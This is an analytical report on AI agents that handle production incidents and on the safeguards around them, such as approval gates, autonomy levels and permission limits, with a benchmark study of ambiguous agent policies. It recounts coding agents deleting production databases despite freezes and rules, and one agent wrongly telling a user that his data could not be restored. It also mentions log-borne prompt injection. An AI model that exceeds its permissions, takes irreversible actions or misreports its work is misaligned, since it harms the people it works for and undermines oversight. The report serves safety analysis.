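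| Justification | Whether the action relates to an open incident | The video service has one |
| Conflicting actions | Whether another change is already under way | An engineer might be draining a second cell |
| Current risk | Whether this is a bad time to act | In the evening peak, the other cells may be nearly full |

The risk assessment covers ongoing deployments, other incidents, the time of day and how much more unreliability the service is allowed. Before draining a cell, the system also confirms that enough spare capacity exists elsewhere, and it limits the rate of such changes worldwide. Like the minimum-capacity rule that AWS added to its S3 tool, these limits apply to people as well as agents.

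If AI Operator asks to act without approval but Actus finds a high risk or something abnormal in production, Actus holds the action and sends it to an engineer for approval. Draining the same cell might therefore need approval at 8 p.m. but not at 4 a.m. This resembles a standard change, except that software checks the conditions just before each change.

After the action, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the change succeeded. Engineers can use a "red button" to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw every agent's permission to act alone.

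None of these checks shows that the diagnosis is right. An open incident means that something is wrong, but not that draining this cell will fix it. Actus could still let the agent drain a healthy cell if the other cells had room for its traffic. The drain would do little damage, but users would keep seeing errors while AI Operator waited to see whether it had worked.

### Google's autonomy levels

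Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by which parts of the work software does:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Resolves new problems that take several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
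| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent starts at L2 and moves up only for specific, well-defined scenarios, after a sustained and statistically significant record of success. Google measures this record by comparing the agent's mitigations with ones that engineers have verified. A proposal must match exactly, so "undo the release" doesn't count unless the agent names the right program and version.

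The boundary between L3 and L4 is less clear than it looks in the table. One of the abilities that define L4 is trying a second mitigation after the first fails, and AI Operator already looks for a new mitigation when an alert doesn't clear.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft offers Azure SRE Agent to customers of its cloud platform, Azure. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, a team can add its runbooks to the agent's knowledge base as text files, and the agent can then follow them to resolve incidents. But Microsoft also promotes the agent as less rigid than a script, because it may respond to the same symptom by restarting a program in one case and adding capacity in another. This flexibility is useful when a runbook doesn't fit the incident, but it also allows the agent to depart from a suitable runbook.

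Customers write response plans to decide which incidents the agent handles. Each plan selects incidents with a filter based on severity, service, type or words in the title, then assigns them to a specialised agent and sets that agent's mode. In Review mode the agent proposes a change and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. In one example from Microsoft's *Incident Response Plans*, serious problems with a web service go to an agent in Review mode, and the most serious database problems go to a different agent in Autonomous mode.

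The filter makes the choice of runbook more predictable, but it depends on someone labelling the incident correctly. If two plans overlap, an incident can go to the wrong agent, or two agents can work on it.

Microsoft has loosened the agent's default settings. In July 2025, according to Microsoft's instructions, the agent needed approval for every action it took on a user's behalf. In March 2026, new response plans still started in Review mode, and an agent-wide setting prevented any plan from using Autonomous mode until someone changed the setting. By June, Autonomous was the default for new plans. The agent-wide setting still started at Review, but it applied only to plans with no mode of their own.

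A team that accepts the defaults will therefore get an agent that can change its systems without asking. But Microsoft advises using Review mode for production incidents, meaning those that affect live systems, and starting every new plan in that mode. Its guidance is also inconsistent. The page on run modes recommends Review for critical infrastructure, but the page on response plans suggests Autonomous for the worst outages and Review for less severe alerts.

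During a severe outage, waiting for approval prolongs the harm. But the system may be in a state the runbook wasn't written for, and a wrong action could make the outage worse. Google requires approval for critical operations and lets agents act alone only in minor incidents, which seems safer while so little is known about how often these agents are wrong.

In review mode, the agent needs approval from an authorized administrator to change Azure infrastructure, but it can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval. Teams that want to control those actions have to add their own rules.

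In Autonomous mode, the agent is limited mainly by its permissions. It can run any operation in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, and has to ask a user for temporary access to run others. Actus gives an agent a short list of actions that engineers have prepared, whereas an Azure customer who wants a similar result has to grant the agent narrow permissions.

### The Kiro team's triage agent

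Amazon's Kiro team, which runs the servers behind the Kiro AI coding tool, gives its agent much less power. The agent triages alarms, working out whether each one is real, what has broken and who is affected. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, when responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and it recommended a next action. The on-call engineer read the evidence and decided what to do.

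The agent has 107 skills, each a written playbook for one situation. At first it sees only an index, and it opens a full playbook when one matches the ticket. Somarouthu reports that putting everything in the agent's standing instructions stops working at about the tenth runbook. Like step-by-step delivery, this design keeps irrelevant text away from the model, but the agent receives the whole playbook, so it can still look ahead.

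For ambiguous judgements, the team asks models from three different companies the same question. If the answers differ, the agent gathers more evidence. Models from different companies are more independent than copies of one model, but they may still have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

Of all the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. That percentage alone is weak evidence of safety, because a single write can delete a database. The agent's read-only access to AWS accounts is a stronger protection, so a bad diagnosis can't lead it to change those accounts.

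Reading isn't completely safe either. Budichenko warns in *AI Agents for Incident Response* that an attacker can make an application log a malicious instruction, which an agent may later read and obey. A read-only agent can't damage the systems it reads, but it could reveal secrets if it has a way to send them out.

The three agents differ most in what they can do before anyone approves:

| Agent | What it may do without approval | What needs a person |
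|---|---|---|
| AI Operator | Investigate, and run registered mitigations for minor incidents if Actus's checks pass | Critical operations, and any request that Actus downgrades |
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | Make any Azure change that its permissions allow | Access that it doesn't already have |
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Read data it has access to, send emails and post messages | Changes to Azure infrastructure |
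| Kiro triage agent | Query systems and post its findings on the ticket | The decision on what to do about the diagnosis |

### What the companies have measured

Google's best evidence is for tools that only assist engineers. One of them, Incident Hypothesis, suggests a likely cause and ways to verify it. In an A/B test, it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report a reduction of about 44% from Investigation Dashboards, which gather an incident's relevant data on one page. They don't describe how they made that comparison, and the figure covers only incidents the dashboards support.

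Other improvements can shorten repair times. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that average repair time at Krafton, a South Korean games company, dropped from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes. The company uses AI to help with debugging and reports, but its engineer Junghun Kim credited the improvement to the response system that people had built. He said AI could still misjudge an incident, and that the risk was too high for critical actions that are hard to undo.

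There is much less evidence about agents acting without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't state how many mitigations it carried out alone or how many were wrong. No one else seems to have published an error rate for such actions. Microsoft's main figure comes from its blog, where vyomnagrani (2025) claims that Azure SRE Agent had saved Microsoft's product teams over 20,000 engineering hours. That figure doesn't measure harmful actions, and the agent could have saved most of those hours through investigation alone.

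An organisation would need a lot of evidence to judge an agent for itself. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than once in 100 actions, engineers would have to see about 300 correct actions in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), assuming that the cases are independent. Microsoft suggests watching an agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching it to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where people consistently approve its proposals. A kind of incident that happens twice a week would produce eight cases in four weeks, and an agent that is wrong one time in ten would get all eight right about 43% of the time.

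That may be good enough for restarting a test server. For an action that could take down a live service, it would make more sense to combine results from many similar systems or keep requiring approval.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

An agent may also be wrong in the same way every time. Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running, gave an example at the QCon London conference in March 2026. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie explains that the servers that run a language model save some of the calculations they have already done on a prompt in a cache. If they lose this cache, they suddenly have to repeat a lot of work.

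On a graph of such an incident, requests roughly double just as the errors appear, and later both fall together. Whenever Palcuie asked Claude to explain the graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that the team should add servers, when the real problem was the lost cache. He had corrected Claude six or seven times. A note in its standing instructions fixed this mistake, but he expected Claude to confuse correlation with cause in the many situations the note didn't cover.

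Google uses a larger version of the same remedy. Its AI Insights system reviews known incidents and passes its findings to agents, according to Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*. This should help with incidents that resemble earlier ones, but is less likely to help with a new incident in which two metrics happen to rise together.

Actus would probably not catch this kind of mistake, because adding capacity is one of its registered mitigations. The request would relate to a real incident, the dry run would show extra servers, and the risk would usually be low. The extra servers might even ease the symptoms while the cache stayed broken.

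The alert may also clear even if the agent's action didn't fix the problem. If the servers rebuild the cache by themselves a few minutes after the agent adds capacity, the errors will stop and AI Operator will treat the incident as resolved. Unless an engineer later finds the real cause, it will look from the record as if extra servers fix this problem, and the agent may be more likely to add them next time.

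Palcuie thinks a team can sometimes act before it knows the cause. When a recent release looks suspicious and is easy to undo, he recommends undoing it and watching whether the errors fall. This is sound when a wrong guess would do little harm. It is much riskier for the database failover, where promoting the replica can lose orders permanently.

Palcuie also has good reason to want agents that look beyond the obvious procedure. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to investigate a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, sent by about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same way, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have reported a software bug and not called the team that handles account abuse. A runbook for server errors might well have led to the same narrow response.

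These examples suggest that an agent should have more freedom to investigate than to act. Checking a surprising theory about fraud takes little effort, but an agent that acts alone on a plausible theory about capacity can waste the most important minutes of an outage. Palcuie was describing Claude in early 2026. Newer models may reason better about causes, but teams would need to test this on incidents whose real cause they know.

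### Approval without reading

All three companies rely on people to catch at least some of an agent's mistakes. Budichenko argues that this doesn't work because people approve AI suggestions without checking them. An engineer who has approved 50 sensible restarts has little reason to study the next one, especially at 3 a.m. He adds that models have given confident explanations whether they were right or wrong. That remark is based on a test of models from 2024, but reviewers still have this problem if they can't judge a proposal's quality from its tone.

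Budichenko's slides don't report how often engineers approve bad mitigations, but a survey of programmers offers some related evidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that 96% of the 1,100 developers SonarSource surveyed did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. People can evidently distrust a system and still not always check its work. However, SonarSource sells code-checking software, and checking code isn't the same task as approving one action during an outage.

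Google's response is to ask people less often. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that as the volume of AI-written code grows, reviewing it line by line will tire engineers and lead them to rubber-stamp it, so they want engineers to review designs and policies instead. They treat L2 approval partly as a temporary stage that builds trust and partly as a fallback when a safety check fails. If only unusual requests reach an engineer, each one should get more attention.

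But the requests that remain will also be the hardest, and the engineer may have had little recent practice. Palcuie worries that experienced engineers will lose their skills and that new ones will never learn from the easier incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive, and expect engineers to concentrate on designing safeguards. Which view is right depends on how often agents will still need human help. If the agent meets a serious incident it can't resolve only once a year, an organisation may have nobody who can handle it unless people practise in simulations, as reactor crews do.

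Another option is to make each request easier to judge. Microsoft's sample request proposes restarting a slow program because of high memory use, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of possible downtime. An engineer can tell from that message how long the program might be down, but not whether memory is the problem. The Kiro agent links every claim to the query behind it, so the engineer can check the evidence. At Anthropic, Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a "todo for a human" wherever it is unsure of something in an incident report, and doesn't treat the report as official until people have resolved every todo. Similar markers in approval requests would direct a tired engineer to the parts that most need checking, although mistakes the model is confident about would go unmarked.

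Careless approval can also weaken the evidence for giving agents more autonomy. When a Google engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which actions fixed it, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestions. Google uses the answers as verified data for evaluating its agents. Engineers who accept suggestions without thinking would make an agent's mistakes look like successes. Microsoft's advice to automate whatever people consistently approve has the same weakness. A company could test how carefully people read proposals by including a few harmless but plainly wrong ones and counting how many are approved.

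Even Budichenko doesn't recommend removing approval. He advises against trusting AI with autonomous execution or unapproved high-risk actions. His objection is a good reason to add other safeguards to approval. If an engineer approves draining a cell without reading the request, a capacity check can still prevent the worst result. After an outage involving its Kiro coding tool, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, so it evidently considers a second person's review worth the delay.

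### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government recommends combining several of these controls. In January 2026 it launched a framework for agentic AI (AI systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text), written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority. The digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework as guidance for organisations in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

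Under the framework, set procedures are a way to limit risk before an agent starts work. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), organisations should define standard operating procedures, give agents only the tools and data they need, and prepare ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. An agent's risk depends partly on whether its actions are reversible and how well the setting tolerates errors. By that standard, the Kiro agent's queries need far fewer limits than a database failover.

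The framework also calls for organisations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Its listed risks include automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too readily, as *Singapore Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports. Organisations still have to choose their checkpoints. For the database failover, the best place would be just before the agent isolates the primary.

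## Coding agents that deleted production systems

A coding agent writes and changes software, and can often run commands on the servers and databases the software uses. Developers rarely give it a runbook. They describe a task, add some general rules and let the agent work out the steps, so it has no approved response when something unexpected happens. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted companies' live (production) databases. Press reports attribute a third deletion, in December 2025, to an Amazon agent, though Amazon disputes that the AI was at fault.

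### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

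Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent later repeated the rule as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". That wording is clear, and it covers deleting a database.

The obstacle seems to have been database queries that returned no data. Under the freeze, the agent had instructions on what not to do, but none on how to deal with missing data. Asking Lemkin would have taken a few minutes.

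SaaStr hadn't realised that Replit used a single database for both development and live data at the time. The agent could therefore do the damage with the access it had for everyday work. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation because, according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce one.

Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. He recovered it manually anyway, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost about 100 hours of working time. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A short recovery runbook would have been useful, because the agent's wrong answer nearly persuaded Lemkin to give up.

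Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback tools and giving the agent access to the missing documentation. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database. The company also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

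### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk). The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

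The agent's written rules forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane says this rule is consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's text didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though most engineers would see that its purpose applied. Crane mentions no instruction for what to do about a credential mismatch.

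An access token, a kind of password for programs, made the deletion possible. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault this was. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listing tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment but conceding that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

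A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS might have needed a token for its production environment to manage live domains, and even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete the database. The only option on Abdelwahab's list with finer permissions is meant for outside apps that act for a user.

The backups seemed to disappear along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

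The permanent damage was much smaller. Railway had separate off-site backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but acknowledged a gap in Railway's system. Its dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

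Abdelwahab argues that agents have no real sense of blast radius and tend to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no data for this comparison, and people also remove more than they intend, as in the 2017 S3 outage. He also claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's new connection for AI tools, because it offers only predefined tools. This is too strong, because although a fixed list rules out other actions, an agent can still choose the wrong tool or use the right one on the wrong database.

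### Kiro and the AWS interruption

The third case is harder to reconstruct. In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks AWS spending. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and the newspaper reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

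Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had contacted it about the problem, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In an earlier Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

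These accounts are compatible because Amazon explains why the deletion was possible and the newspaper explains how it came about. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement includes no figures.

Amazon's statement also omits the task, the instructions Kiro had, any obstacle it met and how engineers restored the service. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Kiro broke a rule, misread an unclear one or did something an engineer had approved. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. If that is right, either someone had changed the default or an engineer had accepted a request without foreseeing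 its consequences. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review, which addresses the second possibility more directly than the first.

Employees also told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. If this means an agent gets the same permissions as the engineer using it, those include dangerous ones that the engineer hardly ever uses.

### Why the confessions are weak evidence

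Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for an explanation. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Cursor's agent wrote a list of rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a written confession.

Neither text shows why the agent acted as it did. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates a plausible reply from the conversation, generally without a separate record of the calculations that led to the earlier command. The question can also contain much of the answer. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and the agent agreed that it had. The agent was also wrong about whether he could restore the data.

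The right remedy depends on why the agent deleted the volume. Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but its explanation isn't enough to establish that this was the cause. If it was, the main problem was that nobody had checked the assumption, and a step to confirm which environments used the volume might have prevented the damage. If the agent would have deleted the volume anyway, that step would have achieved little.

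The log of commands and the information the agent had before each one would be better evidence. Engineers could also recreate the situation with a dummy database and run the agent many times, changing one fact at a time. If labelling the volume "production" stopped most of the deletions, a mistaken belief about the volume would be a more likely cause.

The same caution applies to the obstacle in the Replit case. Fortune attributes the link between the empty queries and the deletion to the agent's answers when questioned, and SaaStr repeats it without describing any independent evidence.

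### What would have prevented the harm

The three possible safeguards would probably have worked to different degrees:

| Incident | A runbook for the situation | An instruction to stop and ask | A permission the agent didn't have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Possibly, if it covered empty query results | No, because a clear one was in force | Yes, with no write access to the live database |
| PocketOS | Probably, if it covered failed credentials | Possibly, if it named this kind of problem | Yes, with a token that couldn't delete production data |
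| Kiro | Unknown, since the task isn't public | Unknown, since the instructions aren't public | Yes, by Amazon's own account |

The PocketOS case is the best argument for a runbook. Credentials fail often enough for a team to anticipate it, and the procedure could be as short as "report which credential failed, change nothing and wait for a new one". Unlike a bare prohibition, that gives the agent something useful to do. Writing the prohibition in capitals is unlikely to work as well, since capitalised keywords achieved little in Schabert and Peters' early trials.

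A badly written runbook could have made things worse, though. If it had told the agent to delete and recreate a broken staging volume, which is reasonable with test data, an agent that mistook the production volume for a staging one would have deleted the same database by following it. The procedure would also need to require that nothing in production uses the volume, and include a reliable way to check.

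No team can write a runbook for every obstacle, so an agent also needs a default for when none applies. Coding agents usually make a new plan, as PLANEX did. When that plan includes a destructive action outside the agreed task, stopping is a better default, since a problem like a failed login in a staging environment can wait until Monday.

The Replit incident shows that an agent can break even an explicit instruction to stop. It doesn't show how often this happens, because cases where agents obey a freeze don't make the news. But even a high success rate may not be enough when an agent has many chances to break a rule. If it obeys the rule 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 independent situations is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). That risk may be tolerable for a rule about formatting code, but not for one that protects a company's only copy of its order records.

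Removing the permission is more dependable because it works however the agent interprets its instructions. Crane also argues that enforcement belongs in the token system and the tools that carry out deletions, not in "a paragraph of text the model is supposed to read and obey".

To restrict an agent's permissions, someone has to know which ones to remove. Lemkin didn't know that his development and live databases were the same, and Crane didn't know that his token could delete live data. Safe defaults from the companies that built the systems, such as Replit's automatic separation of databases, would therefore have helped more than telling users to restrict permissions.

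Some agents also need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. For example, an on-call agent has to be able to move traffic to mitigate many outages. An approval gate is one safeguard, and Railway's 48-hour delay is another. The delay works even if nobody foresees the mistake, as long as somebody notices it in time. It would probably have shortened the PocketOS incident and let Crane end it himself. But it can't help with irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and two days is a long time to wait when deleting leaked personal data.

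### More capable models and the same problem

Deletions have continued with newer models. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* reports that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. These press reports are weaker evidence than the Replit and PocketOS cases, where the company that ran the system confirmed the deletion, but they suggest that a stronger model can still misjudge what a deletion will remove.

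In September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remained difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

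A runbook can settle part of this trade-off in advance by listing which obstacles the agent may work around and which it must report. The agent can retry a failed download or correct a misspelt file name, because a mistake there does little harm. It should ask if the next step needs a credential that nobody supplied for the task, or would delete data the agent didn't create.

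## An airline policy with fifteen gaps

A list of what an agent may and may not do helps only if it settles the case the agent faces. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), Cao, who works at the travel technology company Amadeus, looked for gaps where the written rules leave the answer open in two customer-service policies that researchers use to test AI agents. The airline policy had 15 gaps and the retail policy had two. Agents disagreed with each other when they ran into the airline gaps, and the same agent often decided differently from one run to the next.

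Unlike runbooks, these policies mostly leave the order of work to the agent. But a runbook's conditions, limits and exceptions can be just as vague or incomplete. Gaps in how rules combine should be rarer in a runbook, because a fixed order of steps settles many of those questions, but the agent faces them again as soon as it leaves the written order.

### How τ²-bench tests an agent

Both policies belong to τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to rebook last week's flight for no more than $500. The agent being tested has the policy and tools to read or change a database. The airline's database holds 500 invented customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the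 customer.

After the conversation, software compares the database with the final state the task's author expected. In some tasks it also checks whether the agent gave the customer certain information. Each task has one expected result, so an agent that acts on a different but reasonable reading of the policy scores zero.

The simulated customers also make mistakes. In 13 of 100 airline conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed, the customer's error made the task impossible, so some failures aren't the agent's fault.

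The airline policy gives the agent little room to ask for help. The agent must deny requests that break the policy, and it may transfer a customer to a person only if it can't handle the request "within the scope of your actions". It has no instruction for a request that is allowed on one reading and forbidden on another. Cao counts the transfer rule as one of the gaps, because it could cover requests that the tools can't carry out, requests that the policy forbids, or both.

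### How Cao looked for gaps

Cao went through the policies clause by clause before looking at any agent's behaviour. An AI tool suggested possible ambiguities and a person decided which were real. Each clause had to pass four questions, which would work equally well on a runbook. The last column applies them to the online shop's database failover:

| Test | Question | In the failover runbook |
|---|---|---|
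| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation at all? | Nothing covers planned maintenance on the primary |
| Boundary | Does it cover the edge cases? | Nobody can measure the replica's lag |
| Composition | Is it clear how it combines with other clauses? | A maintenance runbook has already isolated the primary |
| Assumption | Does it depend on something unstated? | "Unreachable" has no definition |

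Cao then ran three models on all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral's Mistral Large 3. Each model tried every task four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. When a run failed, Cao blamed a gap only if three things were true:

- The agent had relied on a particular clause.
- That clause really was ambiguous or silent.
- A competent human agent could have defended the same decision.

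Cao excluded failures caused by the simulated customer or by an unrelated mistake. Cao also excluded tasks whose expected answer was wrong on every reading of the policy, because the error was in the answer key.

The third criterion is a matter of judgement, as Cao acknowledges. The people who labelled Microsoft's troubleshooting guides agreed least often about unclear wording, so a second auditor might well list somewhat different gaps.

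### Five kinds of gap

| Kind | Definition | Example from the airline policy | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | No rule covers the situation | May a customer cancel and rebook to get a change that the rules forbid? | 4 |
| Silence on an edge case | A rule covers the topic but misses a particular case | If a change costs nothing, must the customer still supply a payment method? | 5 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory guidance | Does a customer need insurance to cancel, or only to get a refund? | 0 |
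| Undefined precondition | A rule depends on an idea that the policy never defines | When does the period in "within the last 24 hrs" begin? | 4 |
| Unclear combination | Each rule is clear, but not whether the agent may apply one after the other | May a customer upgrade a ticket and then change the flight? | 2 |

The category of conflicting clauses is empty because Cao disqualified its only entry. One clause lists insurance among the conditions for cancelling a flight, while another describes it as a way to get a full refund. The only task that depended on this conflict had an expected answer that was wrong under either clause, so Cao classed it as a mistake in the answer key. That seems a strange reason to remove the conflict from a list of faults in the policy. *SABER* (2025), an earlier audit, reported contradictory booking policies in the original benchmark's airline tasks.

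The total of 15 also depends on how finely an auditor divides the problems. Two of the gaps concern the same words in the compensation clause, and Cao treats them as a pair when discussing the results.

### The upgrade that may unlock a change

A basic economy ticket is the airline's cheapest and least flexible. The policy has three rules that matter here:

1. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
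2. Customers may change the flights on other tickets, as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same.
3. Any reservation with no flights flown yet, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights".

Suppose a basic economy passenger wants a later flight. Rule 1 forbids the change, but rule 3 lets the passenger pay to upgrade to ordinary economy, and rule 2 allows changes to economy tickets. The policy doesn't specify whether the airline should go by the ticket's current class or its class at booking. If the current class counts, the passenger can upgrade and then change the flight. Otherwise, the upgrade makes no difference.

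The phrase "without changing the flights" at the end of rule 3 is also unclear. It could be a condition on the upgrade, or a reminder that an upgrade doesn't require new flights. The two-step route satisfies both readings, because the flights change only after the upgrade.

Two of the benchmark's tasks depend on this question, and their expected answers were originally opposite. In Task 32, a man travelling with two other people wants to swap a connection in Miami for a nonstop flight, and is willing to upgrade. The expected answer is to upgrade and then change the flights. In Task 45, a passenger with a family emergency asks for a refund, then a new date, then insurance. The expected answer is to refuse all three requests.

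On Task 32, all three models found the two-step route. GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 treated it as allowed, while Kimi-K2-Thinking concluded that the ban on changes would still apply after an upgrade. Even the models that agreed with the answer key rarely got credit. Each model had one run in which it made the upgrade and the change in a single request, which produced the right booking but scored zero.

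### What the gaps did to the scores

Five of the 15 gaps affected a total of seven airline tasks. The table shows how many of four attempts each model got right:

| Task | Question left open | Expected answer | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Can a customer get compensation for a delay without changing or cancelling? | Yes, $50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 27 | The same | Yes, $150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
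| 5 | Should the agent offer compensation to a business passenger who hasn't clearly asked for a change? | No | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | May the customer cancel and rebook to avoid the limits on changes? | No, transfer to a person | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 29 | The same | Change the existing booking | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | Does an upgrade unlock a flight change? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | The same | No | 2 | 3 | 1 |

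The agents succeeded in 37% of runs on these seven tasks and 51% of runs on the other 43. GPT-5 had by far the largest drop, from 64.5% on the other 43 to 32.1% on these seven. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 48.3% to 42.9% and Mistral Large 3 from 40.7% to 35.7%. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were just harder, the strongest model should have dropped least. Removing the seven tasks would raise GPT-5's overall score from 60.0% to 64.5% and widen its lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

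This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tasks 2 and 27 account for the whole drop in the average. On the other five affected tasks, the agents succeeded in 30 of 60 runs (50%), almost exactly the rate for unaffected tasks. GPT-5 still did worse than usual on those five, succeeding 45% of the time, but in only 20 runs.

Tasks 2 and 27 are also the least convincing examples of a gap. Under the policy, the agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Most readers would read this as requiring the change or cancellation first, as GPT-5 did, but the answer key expected a certificate without either. *Benchmark*, from Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for AI agents, warns that 24 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known problems, including answers that contradict the policy by issuing certificates without the required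 preconditions. Seven of Kimi-K2-Thinking's eight runs on these two tasks also ended early because of tool errors or missing data, so they don't show how it read the clause.

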